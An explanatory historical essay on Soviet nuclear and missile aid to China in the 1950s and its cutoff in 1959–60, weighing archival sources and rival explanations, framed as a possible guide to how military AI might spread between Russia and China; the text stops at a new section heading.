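# Soviet weapons aid to China and what it suggests about the spread of military AI between partners who are also rivals

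## What was the Sino-Soviet alliance, and why compare it with military AI?

The Sino-Soviet alliance was a military and political partnership between the Soviet Union and the People's Republic of China, which Mao Zedong's Communist Party founded in 1949. The two governments signed a treaty of alliance in February 1950 but had fallen out badly by the end of the decade. In between, the Soviet Union helped China start a nuclear and missile industry. It agreed in October 1957 to help with nuclear weapons themselves, but withdrew its nuclear specialists in the summer of 1960. China tested its first atomic bomb on 16 October 1964.

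Armed forces now use artificial intelligence to find targets, fly drones and sift intelligence. Governments that work together against a common opponent have reasons to share these systems even when they do not trust one another. Russia and China are the obvious example, and Soviet aid to China's nuclear weapons programme is the best-documented case of the two states sharing a dangerous technology.

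### The 1950 treaty and the Soviet guarantee

Mao travelled to Moscow in the winter of 1949 and proposed a new treaty to Stalin. Moscow had signed the existing one in August 1945 with the Kuomintang government, which Mao's party had just defeated, as China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs explains in *Conclusion of the "Sino-Soviet Treaty of Friendship, Alliance and Mutual Assistance"*. Stalin agreed to replace it. Zhou Enlai, China's premier, and Andrei Vyshinsky, the Soviet foreign minister, signed the new treaty on 14 February 1950. Moscow also lent China $300 million and promised to return a railway and two port cities in Manchuria.

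Article 1 of the *Treaty of Friendship, Alliance and Mutual Assistance* (1950), in "The World and Japan" Database, required the Soviet Union and China to give each other "military and other assistance with all the means at its disposal" if either was attacked by Japan or a state allied with Japan. American forces occupied Japan at the time, so the clause was aimed at the United States. The parties also promised to join no alliance against each other and to consult on all important international questions of common interest. The treaty ran for thirty years.

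The treaty does not mention nuclear weapons. The Soviet nuclear guarantee rested on the phrase "all the means" and on what Stalin conveyed to Mao in person. The Soviet Union had tested its first bomb in August 1949, and Stalin invited Mao to watch a film of the explosion. In *Between Aid and Restriction*, the historians Shen and Xia (2012) read the film and the treaty phrase together as the offer of a nuclear umbrella, a promise to protect an ally with one's own nuclear weapons. The historian Victor Gobarev argued that Zhou proposed the phrase and that the Soviet side accepted it reluctantly. Shen and Xia answer that similar wording was already in a draft of 9 January, before Zhou had left Beijing. If their dating is right, Moscow volunteered the guarantee.

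China still wanted its own bomb, largely because of American threats. President Truman ordered nuclear-armed bombers to the Pacific during the Korean War, and Washington threatened China again in the Taiwan Strait crisis of 1954–55. The National Museum of Nuclear Science & History, in *Chinese Nuclear Program* (2018), quotes Mao's conclusion that "we have to have this thing". China also wanted status, as Western governments refused to accept the People's Republic as China's representative at the United Nations. The Wilson Center's *Sino-Soviet Nuclear Relations* reports the scholar Nicola Horsburgh Leveringhaus's view that Mao assumed nuclear weapons would raise the country's standing.

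The umbrella did not meet either need, because Moscow kept the decision to use Soviet weapons. Its terms were also narrow: Article 1 covered an attack on China, but it was far from clear that it covered a war growing out of China's own campaign to take Taiwan. Shen and Xia argue that what Mao learned about the bomb in Moscow hardened his resolve not to depend on Soviet protection. They are inferring a private motive, but later events fit the inference. In October 1954 Mao asked Nikita Khrushchev, who was then competing to succeed Stalin, for help with nuclear weapons. Khrushchev replied that Soviet protection made a Chinese bomb unnecessary and that China should spend its money on economic growth. He offered a small research reactor instead. Three months later the Chinese leadership approved a weapons programme.

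Mao's public remarks are a poor guide to the party's interest in nuclear weapons. In 1946 he called the atomic bomb a "paper tiger". Shen and Xia think he did so partly to keep the party's followers from being frightened. Afterwards, the head of the party's secret service began recruiting Chinese scientists abroad, especially specialists in rockets and nuclear energy.

### What a nuclear weapons programme needs

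A state that wants nuclear weapons needs fissile material, a working device and a means of delivery.

Fissile material is the uranium or plutonium that can sustain an explosive chain reaction. Producing it is usually the hardest part of building a nuclear weapon, because it requires mines, chemical works, and either an enrichment plant for uranium or reactors and separation works for plutonium. China planned to produce both materials, with an enrichment plant at Lanzhou and a plutonium complex at Jiuquan. Each site needed large amounts of specialised equipment and operators who could keep it running.

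Designing the device, meaning the bomb itself, takes physicists, explosives engineers, precision workshops and a place to test it. China built a research base at Haiyan and a test site at Lop Nur. Delivery requires aircraft or missiles, and a missile industry needs its own engineers, factories and trained launch crews. Qian Xuesen, a rocket scientist who had trained and worked in the United States, ran the Chinese missile programme from 1956. China first fired a missile with a live nuclear warhead in October 1966, two years after its first nuclear test, so a successful explosion did not yet give it a usable missile force.

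Shen and Xia cite an estimate that the United States and the Soviet Union each needed five to seven years to turn nuclear science into weapons. China began with weaker industry and under a Western trade embargo, and they conclude that it could not have kept to a similar timetable without Soviet help.

### Five terms

*Military AI* is AI that armed forces use in target recognition, autonomous drones, command software, cyber operations, intelligence analysis and other military work. One example is a drone that can steer itself to its target after losing its radio link.

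*Diffusion* is the spread of a capability from the states that first have it to others, by gift, sale, copying, theft or independent work. It can continue past the first recipient. For example, China received Soviet nuclear help in the 1950s, and Chinese scientists later passed bomb technology to Pakistan, according to the National Museum of Nuclear Science & History.

*Tacit knowledge* is know-how that people learn through practice and from one another, and that documents don't fully convey. When Soviet missiles reached China at the end of 1957, Soviet officers and soldiers came with them and spent three months training Chinese crews one to one.

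*Entrapment* happens when an ally draws a state into a conflict it does not want. In the summer of 1958, without consulting Moscow, China shelled Jinmen, an island held by the rival Chinese government on Taiwan. The Soviet diplomat Roland Timerbaev later wrote that Khrushchev came to fear China's leaders would drag the Soviet Union into a conflict with the United States.

*Allied rivals* are states that cooperate against a common adversary while competing with or distrusting each other. In the early 1950s, the Soviet Union guaranteed China's security but intended to remain the only nuclear power in the socialist bloc. Outsiders can easily miss such a rivalry. While the alliance still held, CIA analysts wrote in an estimate that the two countries presented "a united front to the world" and that Western pressure would not disrupt their solidarity.

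### The comparison

When allied rivals share a dangerous technology, how much does the stronger partner hand over, what makes it stop sharing, and what does the weaker one keep? Do the answers from the 1950s also apply to military AI?

Nuclear technology and AI are comparable partly because both are dual-use, meaning that the same equipment or knowledge serves civilian and military purposes. The Soviet Union supplied China's first research reactor for peaceful work, but Shen and Xia find that Mao meant from the outset to use such help as the basis for a weapons programme. Similarly, software that sorts satellite images of crops can be adapted to sort images of tanks. Both cases also involve a stronger and a weaker partner whose shared adversary is the United States.

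Today it is less obvious whether Russia or China is the stronger partner. China has a much larger AI industry, but Russia has years of recent combat experience. China can already learn from some of that experience without any formal transfer. An article in China Brief (2025) reports that Chinese military experts have studied drones and autonomous systems in Russia's war in Ukraine for lessons about a conflict over Taiwan.

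The two cases differ in several other ways that could make the older one a poor guide.

| | Soviet nuclear aid to China | Military AI between Russia and China |
|---|---|---|
| What passes between partners | Plants, materials, documents, specialists | Software, data, chips, drones, and model weights (the numbers that make up a trained AI model) |
| Cost of a further copy | Very high, since each state needs its own plants | Close to nothing for software and weights, though the chips to run them are physical goods |
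| Other suppliers | Few, and none on the Soviet scale | Many, including private companies and open-weight models that anyone can download |
| Stronger partner | The Soviet Union | China in industry, Russia in combat experience |
| Legal tie | A mutual-defence treaty | No mutual-defence treaty |
| Outward sign of success | A test explosion that other states can detect | Nothing comparable |
| Useful life of the technology | Decades | Sometimes months |

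### The evidence and its limits

Most of what historians know about the Soviet role in China's bomb program comes from Chinese diplomatic files and provincial archives, Russian party and foreign ministry papers, memoirs, and interviews, each of which has its own bias.

The Chinese Foreign Ministry files contain cables, memoranda and records of meetings with Soviet officials. They are good evidence of dates and of what each side told the other, but weak evidence of motives, because governments give each other the reasons that suit them. In June 1959 Moscow wrote to Beijing that it was withholding a sample atomic bomb, known as the teaching model, to avoid upsetting test-ban talks in Geneva. Shen and Xia attribute the decision largely to Khrushchev's anger and alarm over China's conduct in 1958, which Moscow did not mention in the letter.

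Provincial archives are useful because Beijing sent copies of leaders' speeches to the provinces. For example, a June 1958 speech in which Mao talked of making atomic and hydrogen bombs within ten years comes from the archive of Jilin province, in the north-east. Such copies are often only excerpts, and they record what the leadership wanted officials to hear but seldom the argument that came before.

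Historians of Chinese foreign policy, including Shen, have also used archives in Russia and eastern Europe (Ghosh and Urbansky 2017, *Introduction*). According to a guide from the American Historical Association, influence over Soviet foreign policy shifted between the party's International Department and the Foreign Ministry, so the real story of a decision is sometimes in one Moscow archive and sometimes in the other. The same guide describes the archives of the Politburo, the top leadership body, as closed. Shen and Xia rely solely on a Russian historian's book for several of the party documents they use.

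Memoir writers tend to justify themselves. Khrushchev claimed to have kept no secrets from the Chinese, but Shen and Xia use the specialists' own accounts to show that he exaggerated. Chinese histories, by contrast, emphasize what China achieved alone after 1959. Interviews add details missing from the files, but Shen conducted many of them in 2001 and 2002, more than forty years after the events. The sources also disagree on numbers. A former Chinese vice-minister recalled more than 1,000 Soviet specialists in the nuclear ministry, while Russian sources give 640.

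Historians can no longer check most of the Chinese diplomatic record at its source. The Foreign Ministry Archive opened in 2004 and closed abruptly in 2012. *China's Foreign Ministry Archive*, a historian's account of a 2017 visit published by the Wilson Center, reports that when the archive reopened in 2013 the ministry had reclassified about 90 per cent of the files, leaving some 8,000 documents. Nearly all of these were in series 113 and 117, on international organisations and protocol, whereas almost every Foreign Ministry file that Shen and Xia cite has a number beginning with 109. *The Chinese Archive* (Nasser and Foreman, 2023) reports that the ministry had restored none of the withdrawn files by 2023, and links the closure to a Japanese journalist's alleged discovery there of an awkward document about disputed islands. The 2017 visitor thought that nobody outside knew the exact reason.

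Access to China's local archives varies. The Archives Law of 1987 generally opened files after thirty years, and a revision in force since 2021 shortened the wait to twenty-five. The 1987 law exempted files touching the security or "vital interests" of the state, and *Researching the History of the People's Republic of China* (Kraus, 2016), based on work in 25 Chinese archives, found that access was often conditional or temporary. Sichuan province has since removed all its post-1949 records from view. *When it comes to archival research, nationality and nation-state matter* (Goh, 2026) describes how an archive in Xiamen turned away a foreign doctoral student with a letter of introduction in late 2025, while Shanghai's municipal archive admitted the same student without one. According to *Russian History without Russia* (Bryson, 2025), Russian archives are officially open, but visa problems,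 reclassification and a 2025 rule on advance permission keep most Western scholars out.

The Foreign Ministry records that remain publicly available are copies. More than 600 are in the Wilson Center's *Chinese Foreign Policy Database*, most of them probably copied while the ministry's archive was still open. The Trump administration defunded the Wilson Center in 2025, a decision Kramer (2025) laments in *A Tribute to the Woodrow Wilson Center*, and the translated documents are now publicly available in the University of Maryland's *Digital Archive*. They are not a representative sample, because researchers copied what interested them. Messingschlager (2026) also argues, in *Conditional Access and Epistemic Resilience in European China Studies*, that the gaps in what China still releases follow political sensitivity, and nuclear weapons are among the most sensitive subjects.

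Even with better records, the Sino-Soviet alliance would be only one case. It can suggest a mechanism, such as an ally accepting a nuclear guarantee and building its own bomb anyway, but it cannot establish a rule. Japan and West Germany lived under an American guarantee for decades and built no bomb. The Chinese case also involved Mao's ambitions, Khrushchev's troubles at home and the dispute over Taiwan, and nobody can tell from it alone which of them caused the outcome.

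## Why did the Soviet Union help, and why did it stop?

In October 1954 Khrushchev refused to help Mao build a nuclear weapon. In October 1957 he promised China a sample one, but he broke that promise in June 1959, and by August 1960 he had withdrawn every Soviet nuclear specialist from China. Aid grew when Khrushchev needed something from Beijing, and the record of those years is fairly clear. Historians disagree more about the reasons for the cutoff, meaning a supplier's decision to stop help already promised or under way.

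| Date | Soviet step | Moscow's situation |
|---|---|---|
| October 1954 | Khrushchev refuses help with a bomb and offers a research reactor | He is competing to succeed Stalin |
| January–April 1955 | Accords on uranium prospecting, a reactor and a cyclotron | Soviet industry is short of uranium |
| August 1956 | Accord on building a Chinese nuclear industry | Khrushchev has denounced Stalin and unsettled the bloc |
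| September 1956 | Limited offer of missile training | Moscow is calling for an end to nuclear tests |
| March 1957 | Two sample missiles and a few teachers | China has helped Moscow through the Polish and Hungarian crises |
| 15 October 1957 | Agreement to help with nuclear weapons | Khrushchev has beaten his rivals, with Mao's approval |
| 29 September 1958 | Supplementary agreement setting completion dates | China is shelling Jinmen |
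| February 1959 | Agreement on naval aid | Moscow is stalling over the teaching model |
| 20 June 1959 | Letter withholding the teaching model | Test-ban talks are under way in Geneva |
| 23 August 1960 | Last nuclear specialists have left | The two parties are quarrelling openly |

### A reactor instead of a bomb

Khrushchev went to Beijing in the autumn of 1954 for the fifth anniversary of the People's Republic. About two weeks earlier, Soviet commanders had exploded a nuclear bomb during an exercise at the Totsk range, with the Chinese military leaders Zhu De and Peng Dehuai among their guests. Mao then asked Khrushchev for help with the bomb. Timerbaev, in the PIR Center's *Yaderny Kontrol Digest* (1998), gives the reply as a member of the Soviet delegation and the Soviet ambassador, Pavel Yudin, reported it. Khrushchev said that if Moscow gave China the bomb, the Americans would give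 theirs to West Germany. Mao answered that the two camps were already unequal, since Britain had the bomb and France was working on one, but Khrushchev laughed this off.

Khrushchev wanted Chinese backing against his rivals at home, so he could not send Mao away with nothing. However, he was also becoming interested in arms control. In April 1954 Igor Kurchatov, the physicist who led the Soviet bomb project, and other scientists had warned him that a war fought with thermonuclear weapons could end life on earth. By September Soviet diplomats at the United Nations had accepted that half of any agreed cut in conventional forces could come before a ban on nuclear weapons. A Chinese bomb would have complicated that bargaining, but a small reactor for research and training would not, at least for some years. Gobarev counts Khrushchev's answer as a refusal and Shen and Xia count it as a compromise,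 but they differ mainly in emphasis.

The Soviet Union and China reached several civilian nuclear accords in 1955 and 1956. On 17 January 1955, two days after the Chinese leadership secretly approved its nuclear weapons programme, the Soviet government announced that it would help China and several east European states with the peaceful use of atomic energy. Three days later the two governments agreed to prospect for uranium in China together, and in April they signed an accord on a reactor and a cyclotron, a machine for nuclear physics research. In March 1956 eleven socialist countries set up a joint nuclear research institute at Dubna, outside Moscow, with the Soviet Union paying half the cost and China a fifth. An accord of 17 August 1956 extended Soviet help to China's nuclear industry.

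The 1955 accord gave Moscow access to uranium. The Soviet Union was short of it, Timerbaev writes, and China promised to sell it whatever was left over from Chinese needs. John Lewis and Xue Litai, in a standard history of the Chinese bomb, argued that Moscow pledged large-scale help in the winter of 1955–56 in order to get the ore. Shen and Xia reject this, citing a revision of the accord in the summer of 1956 under which Moscow gave up its investment and left China to run its own mines. The historian Austin Jersild, in the Cold War International History Project's *Sharing the Bomb among Friends*, describes the same revision as a Chinese favour, in which China gave up a clause reserving the uranium for its own use and began exporting it. Both accounts rest on a single file from the now largely closed Foreign Ministry Archive. Uranium was probably a reason for the 1955 accord, but it does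 little to explain why Moscow agreed to help with weapons two years later.

Soviet officials must have had a good idea where the civilian aid was leading. Ivan Arkhipov, the chief Soviet adviser in China, recalled that while the reactor was still being built, the Chinese repeatedly told the Soviet side that they wanted to learn how to extract material for a bomb. Moscow declined to respond, and work on the reactor continued.

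### What Mao's support was worth

On the day the two governments signed the nuclear industry accord, the Chinese planning chief Li Fuchun wrote to the Soviet premier, Nikolai Bulganin, to ask for comprehensive help with missiles. China could not present a missile programme as peaceful, and in its reply of 13 September 1956 Moscow offered only places for 50 Chinese students, some teaching materials, and specialists to lecture in Chinese universities. Marshal Nie Rongzhen, who directed the Chinese weapons effort, was "very disappointed".

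Khrushchev's government had publicly called in July for a halt to nuclear tests, and it wanted China's endorsement. Shen and Xia argue that Moscow could hardly get that endorsement without giving China nuclear help, but that a Chinese weapons programme would damage the negotiations the endorsement was meant to serve. In 1956 Moscow responded by offering China very little nuclear help.

Events in eastern Europe improved China's position. In February 1956 Khrushchev denounced Stalin at the Twentieth Congress of the Soviet party, and by October Moscow faced a defiant party leadership in Poland and an uprising in Hungary. China helped Moscow handle both crises, and Nie later said this help had made the Soviets more forthcoming. On 30 March 1957 Moscow agreed to send five teachers and two sample missiles of an old type derived from Germany's wartime V-2. Eight days earlier, the Soviet embassy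 had given Beijing a disarmament proposal that would have banned the production of nuclear-capable missiles.

In June 1957 three senior colleagues, Vyacheslav Molotov, Georgii Malenkov and Lazar Kaganovich, tried to remove Khrushchev from the leadership. He defeated them and had the Central Committee expel them, but he still had enemies in the party and could not be sure how other communist parties would react. On 5 July he sent Anastas Mikoyan, another Soviet leader, to China to find out what Mao thought, and Mao backed Khrushchev.

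The Soviet attitude to weapons aid changed within weeks. In June, Nie asked Arkhipov for help with atomic bombs and missiles, and Arkhipov could only say that he would wait for instructions. On 22 July he told Nie that Moscow was willing. Nie then led a delegation of more than 40 people to Moscow, where the Soviet side produced a draft agreement after less than a week of talks. The chief Soviet negotiator, Mikhail Pervukhin, remarked that his government had never offered such an agreement before. The two sides signed the agreement on 15 October 1957. It committed the Soviet Union to help China build a complete atomic industry, to assist with missiles, and to supply the teaching model and its documents.

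Shen and Xia conclude that Khrushchev personally decided on the defence agreement to reward Mao. Clemens (1965) had come close to this view in *Moscow and Arms Control* without any archives. He wondered why Khrushchev would make such a concession after he had beaten his rivals and launched the first Sputnik, and he pointed to the conference of communist parties in Moscow in November 1957. Polish and other east European leaders came hoping for more independence, but Mao surprised them by insisting on a socialist camp "headed by the Soviet Union". Clemens thought Khrushchev may have offered the defence agreement in return. He doubted whether the two governments had really signed on 15 October and whether Moscow had promised a sample bomb, since his main source was a hostile Chinese statement of 1963. Chinese files, including a letter of April 1958 in which Khrushchev discusses delivery of the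 teaching model, have since confirmed both.

*The Secret Negotiations of N.S. Khrushchev and Mao Zedong, July-August 1958* (Pantsov and Pivovarov, 2024) dates Khrushchev's decision to the spring of 1957, before the leadership fight. It relies on an article co-written by a Soviet weapons designer, Evgeny Negin, and adds that Soviet atomic scientists reached China in May. If that date is right, Khrushchev cannot have been rewarding Mao for his support in July. But the later date fits the documents better, because the scientists who came in May worked at a civilian research institute, and in June the chief Soviet adviser still had no instructions on weapons. Even an early decision could still have been repayment of a political debt, since China had helped over Poland and Hungary by then.

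### The quarrels of 1958

China at first returned the favour by publicly declaring its full support when Moscow proposed in December 1957 that the nuclear powers stop testing for two or three years, as the Wilson Center notes. Khrushchev evidently thought he could pursue a test ban and arm China at the same time. On 4 April 1958 he told Zhou Enlai, in what Jersild calls a blunt letter, that Moscow would seek arms control agreements with the United States and Britain. On 24 April he wrote again to assure Zhou that a Soviet commission would rapidly arrange delivery of the teaching model.

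The first quarrel of 1958 was over a radio station. Moscow needed a powerful long-wave transmitter on the Chinese coast to reach its submarines in the Pacific, and on 18 April the Soviet defence minister, Rodion Malinovsky, proposed that the two countries build it together. The Soviet Union would pay 70 per cent of an estimated 110 million roubles. China wanted the station, and Zhou had welcomed an earlier version of the idea in 1956. But Mao insisted that China pay the full cost and be the sole owner, with both countries using the station, and in August Moscow gave in.

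The proposal for a joint submarine fleet did more damage. In June Zhou asked for help building up the Chinese navy. Yudin came back from Moscow on 21 July and told Mao that the Soviet Union would prefer a joint fleet, split equally and based in Chinese ports. Mao was furious, and the next day he lectured Yudin for five hours on the slights that Stalin and his successors had inflicted on the Chinese party. He asked sarcastically whether the two countries should also run their armies, industry, agriculture and schools jointly. The proposal reminded Mao of the joint companies through which Stalin had kept some control over parts of the Chinese economy.

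Khrushchev always claimed that Yudin had garbled the message, and Soviet papers give this some support. Mikoyan's unsent draft of a letter to Mao proposed only a high-level meeting about building up the Chinese fleet. However, nobody knows what Khrushchev told Yudin in person, and Khrushchev later admitted that he had hoped for a submarine base on the Chinese coast. Years afterwards he conceded that he and his colleagues had underestimated the "nationalist feelings of the Chinese leadership".

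Khrushchev flew to Beijing on 31 July to repair the damage. The Soviet record, *First Conversation between N.S. Khrushchev and Mao Zedong* (1958), opens with Mao declaring that cooperation was assured for 10,000 years and Khrushchev suggesting that they meet again in 9,999 to discuss the next period. Mao then shouted at him, according to Pantsov and Pivovarov, and held the following day's talks beside a swimming pool. After the final meeting on 3 August, the two men announced complete unity of views in a communiqué. Soviet embassy staff nevertheless told the nuclear specialists in China that they could start packing.

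On 23 August China began shelling Jinmen without consulting Moscow, and the world held Moscow partly responsible for a crisis it had not chosen. Moscow may have had some warning. In mid-July an American news agency had reported that China was planning a campaign against Taiwan. The Soviet Foreign Ministry wanted Yudin to warn Beijing against it, but Khrushchev and Mikoyan decided not to burden him with the message. Khrushchev's son Sergei also claimed that the Chinese asked during the summit for a promise of support in taking the islands, and that his father evaded the question. Pantsov and Pivovarov mention no such request in their summary of the Soviet records of the talks.

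Whatever Khrushchev knew beforehand, he supported China during the crisis. On 7 September he warned President Eisenhower that Moscow would treat an attack on China as an attack on the Soviet Union. On 16 September he told the Chinese ambassador that Mao should step up the bombardment, and offered to send bombers armed with rockets, with Soviet crews under Chinese command. The offer displeased Beijing because it would again have put Soviet equipment on Chinese territory that China did not own.

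The same crisis led to a more technical dispute. During fighting over Wenzhou, on the Chinese coast, Taiwanese aircraft fired several Sidewinders, new American heat-seeking air-to-air missiles, and one came down without exploding. Soviet advisers told Moscow, which asked to examine it. The Chinese did not reply at first, then said they could not hand the missile over because they were studying it themselves. Khrushchev was so angry that he withdrew an offer of material on the R-12, a newer Soviet missile that could carry a nuclear warhead. After several months the Chinese handed over the Sidewinder, but it had been badly reassembled and the heat-sensing element was missing. Soviet specialists could not tell whether the Chinese had lost the part or kept it.

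Khrushchev treated the episode as a test of whether China would help the Soviet Union in return. The Soviet Union was supplying China with weapons, documents and instructors, but China would not lend it one captured missile. Shen and Xia see the Sidewinder quarrel as the immediate cause of his decision to withhold the teaching model. They cite Khrushchev's memoir for this, so the story is better evidence of his resentment than of what happened to the missing part.

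Soviet aid continued after the shelling began. Five weeks later, on 29 September 1958, the two governments signed a supplementary agreement that set 1959 or 1960 as the completion date for nuclear projects. In October Moscow told Beijing that the teaching model was on its way. But relations were cooling. On 30 October Khrushchev asked his colleagues to reduce trade with China "somewhat, not sharply", and during 1958 the number of Soviet specialists of all kinds in China fell from 2,419 to 1,285.

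### The letter of 20 June 1959

Moscow now began to find reasons for delay. Soviet officials asked the Chinese to build a special storeroom for the teaching model, then complained that it was not secure enough. The Chinese improved the security, and Soviet inspectors approved it. Meanwhile the model and its documents sat under constant guard in two or three sealed railway cars in the Soviet Union for about half a year. Sergei Khrushchev writes that his father consulted the minister in charge of nuclear weapons and concluded that, unless relations improved, China should master the technology "the later the better". By May 1959 his father had decided to withhold the model.

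The final decision was prompted by a telephone call from Aleksandr Churin, a deputy minister responsible for the nuclear weapons industry, who asked the Central Committee what he should do with the shipment. Khrushchev called a meeting of the Presidium, as the Soviet party then called its top leadership body, and the members decided against sending it. Khrushchev recalled in his memoirs that the decision was difficult because China was sure to retaliate, but that his government could not supply a bomb "like obedient slaves" to people who were berating it. Officials later had the model and the blueprints destroyed. It is uncertain what the members argued at the meeting, since the usual account is Khrushchev's own.

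A Soviet diplomat handed Moscow's explanation for stopping to Zhou Enlai on 26 June. The CPSU Central Committee's *Letter from the Communist Party of the Soviet Union Central Committee* (1959), dated 20 June, begins with a long report on the Geneva talks, where the Soviet Union, the United States and Britain were negotiating a ban on nuclear tests. They had agreed on most of the articles, and a British proposal to allow a fixed number of inspections in each country every year had brought an accord closer. According to the letter, Western governments might wreck these efforts and the summit meeting due to follow if they learned that Moscow was giving China a sample weapon.

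The Central Committee therefore proposed that Soviet specialists concentrate on helping China build a nuclear industry, including the production of fissile material. The committee reasoned that China would need at least two years to produce any and would have no use for the weapon data before then. In the meantime, Moscow would learn how serious the West was about a test ban, and the two parties could decide how to act together. The committee also renewed its promise that Soviet nuclear weapons would protect every socialist country in a war.

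The committee's letter did not mention the agreement of 15 October 1957. It treated the teaching model as a new request from a Chinese minister that had come at an inconvenient time, although Khrushchev had promised the model in writing. The delay was also less temporary than it looked, because the committee warned that a Chinese nuclear test would give Western countries grounds to abandon a test ban once it was in force. If the Geneva talks succeeded, China would therefore face a Soviet request never to test.

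Beijing took the letter as a breach. In August 1963 the Chinese government said publicly that Moscow "unilaterally tore up" the 1957 agreement as a gift to Eisenhower for Khrushchev's visit to the United States in September 1959. The claim that Moscow tore up the agreement is overstated, since Moscow offered in the letter to continue a large part of the aid. The claim that it was a gift to Eisenhower is harder to judge, because the letter came nearly three months before the visit, but the committee was openly concerned about a coming summit with the West.

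Shen and Xia argue that Khrushchev intended the decision as a warning and had no plan to end military aid. The naval talks are their best evidence. In early February 1959, while Khrushchev was still angry about the Sidewinder, the Soviet government signed an agreement to help China build five types of naval vessel, sell it two types of missile, and let it manufacture the equipment. The Chinese navy's leaders were delighted, though Mao resented Moscow's refusal to help with nuclear-powered submarines. In September 1959, three months after the letter, Khrushchev personally approved sending six more specialists in defence technology to China for one or two years, which he would hardly have done if he wanted to end the relationship.

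The letter failed as a warning. The Chinese leadership resolved to build the bomb on its own and later gave the project the code number 596, after the year and month of the letter.

### From warning to withdrawal

Khrushchev and the Chinese leaders quarrelled again when he visited Beijing in October 1959. China's border dispute with India, a country that Moscow was courting, had added to their grievances. By February 1960 the Chinese embassy in Moscow was reporting that Soviet officials met every request about nuclear weapons with indifference, delay or refusal. In March the party leadership tightened the rules on what Soviet scientists could tell foreigners.

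In April 1960 the Chinese party began publishing ideological attacks on Soviet policy. Two months later the Soviet Union began recalling its nuclear specialists, starting at the Institute of Atomic Energy. On 6 July eight specialists at a nuclear design institute in Beijing received orders to go home, and on 8 July five engineers installing equipment at the Lanzhou enrichment plant left. On 18 July the Soviet embassy told the Chinese Foreign Ministry that Moscow was withdrawing all its specialists, civilian and military, because of "unfriendly" treatment by the Chinese authorities. The last specialists in the nuclear industry had left by 23 August.

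The Soviet Union first broke the agreement of 15 October 1957 after 20 months, and it withdrew its help completely after 34. The supplementary agreement of September 1958, which was supposed to set a firm timetable for the aid, had been in force for less than nine months when Khrushchev's letter arrived. These periods were short compared with the time it takes to build an enrichment plant, and Chinese planners had assumed that Soviet help would last through their second five-year plan, which ran to 1962.

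Moscow lost China's diplomatic support as well. When Khrushchev called for complete disarmament at the United Nations in September 1960, the Chinese Foreign Ministry told its embassies that China could not agree while imperialism existed. Three years earlier it had endorsed a Soviet test-ban proposal within days.

### Why Khrushchev stopped

Victor Gobarev, who had access to Russian sources in the 1990s, saw Khrushchev as the last romantic believer in world socialist revolution. In his account, Khrushchev armed China out of solidarity with his most important ally, then gradually realised that Mao might one day turn the weapons on the Soviet Union. Khrushchev's memoirs support the claim about solidarity, describing the aid as something the two countries obviously needed for their common defence. But he had turned Mao down in 1954 and rationed missile aid in 1956, when his socialist convictions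 were presumably just as strong, so solidarity does not explain the timing.

The second part of Gobarev's explanation has a similar difficulty, because Soviet leaders had known for years how Mao and his colleagues talked about nuclear war. The Chinese ambassador told a Soviet deputy minister in early 1955 that China could lose 100 million people in an American attack and fight on. Mao said much the same to Yudin in May 1956. In November 1957 he shocked the Moscow conference by saying that if half of mankind died in a nuclear war, the other half would live under socialism. These remarks did not slow the aid at the time. According to Jersild, Soviet officials carefully compiled a list of such statements after the withdrawal of 1960, which suggests that they were looking for a justification. Khrushchev also offered in June 1959 to go on helping China produce the fissile material, which would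 have been unwise if he feared a Chinese bomb. Soviet engineers were still installing equipment at Lanzhou a year later.

Timerbaev thought that Khrushchev "apparently" stopped the aid because he feared being drawn into a conflict over the offshore islands. He had reason to worry. In September 1958 Eisenhower decided that he might use nuclear weapons to defend the islands, and said so publicly. Khrushchev complained to Mao in person that, although he was China's ally, he did not know what China would do the next day. But his conduct during the crisis is hard to reconcile with panic. He urged Mao to intensify the shelling and offered him bombers, and his government signed the supplementary nuclear agreement before the end of September.

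Fear of being dragged into an American war also doesn't fully explain why Khrushchev withheld the teaching model. That risk came from Moscow's guarantee to China, which he renewed in the same letter. If it had been his only worry, he could have loosened the guarantee and let China look after itself. The argument works better in a weaker form, in which the shelling persuaded Khrushchev that Mao was too reckless to have his own bomb while Moscow stood behind him. Shen and Xia say something close to this about Jinmen.

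One explanation is that Khrushchev gave Mao nuclear technology in return for political support, and no longer needed that support once his position was secure. Chinese behaviour in 1958 then gave him reasons to retaliate by stopping the aid. This explanation fits the dates of the offers better than any other. The offers of 1954 and March 1957, and the major concession of October 1957, all came when Khrushchev was in political difficulty or had just got out of it with Chinese help. If this explanation is right, the aid depended heavily on one man's insecurity at home, and China could not have counted on it for long even without the Jinmen crisis.

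No document published so far records Khrushchev saying that he was responding to how Mao had treated him, so that explanation is still an inference from timing. The case for retaliation is also less clear than it looks, because the Sidewinder quarrel took place in late 1958 and the letter came in June 1959, by which time the Geneva talks had made real progress. The test ban, which Shen and Xia treat mainly as a pretext, may have been a real reason. Moscow had been pursuing a ban since 1956, and Arkhipov recalled that China left a Soviet request for support on the issue unanswered in 1958. When asked in 1959 for its view on the spread of nuclear weapons, Beijing replied that it expected Moscow to honour its agreements. By then Khrushchev had to choose between a test ban and giving China the teaching model, and the Chinese had given him little reason to choose the model.

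Lorenz Lüthi's 2008 history *The Sino-Soviet Split* treats ideology as the main cause of the breakdown, tracing it to disagreements over Stalin's legacy, peaceful coexistence with the West, and how to build a socialist economy. The two parties' own accounts support this view. Clemens notes that the Chinese dated the trouble from the Twentieth Congress in 1956. Moscow first dated it from the Chinese attacks of 1960, and later from 1958, the year of Mao's Great Leap Forward, a drive for rapid growth through mass labour. In *On the Struggle for the Solidarity of the International Communist Movement*, published during the years of open dispute, Moscow accused Beijing of trying to discredit everything the 1956 congress had decided, including the campaign against the cult of Stalin.

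Both governments wrote these accounts after the break, when each wanted to appear as the guardian of correct doctrine. Before then, the two parties could keep their differences quiet when it suited them. In a conversation published by the Wilson Center, a Chinese leader says his party should not yet criticise Stalin in public because it needs good relations with Moscow. He complains about the harm that Stalin's international organisation did to the Chinese revolution, and Mao's tirades at Yudin in 1958 were about the same history. These complaints sound more like injured national pride than a dispute about Marxism. Moscow also signed the 1957 agreement 20 months after the congress that supposedly began the quarrel.

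Ideology explains the second step more convincingly. Moscow held back one item in June 1959 and removed every specialist in the summer of 1960. Nothing comparable to Jinmen or the Sidewinder happened in between, but the argument about coexistence with the West became public. The recall also covered engineers in steelworks and power stations, whose absence did nothing to keep China from a bomb, so fear of Chinese nuclear weapons cannot have been the main motive.

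## What did the Soviet Union hand over, and what did it hold back?

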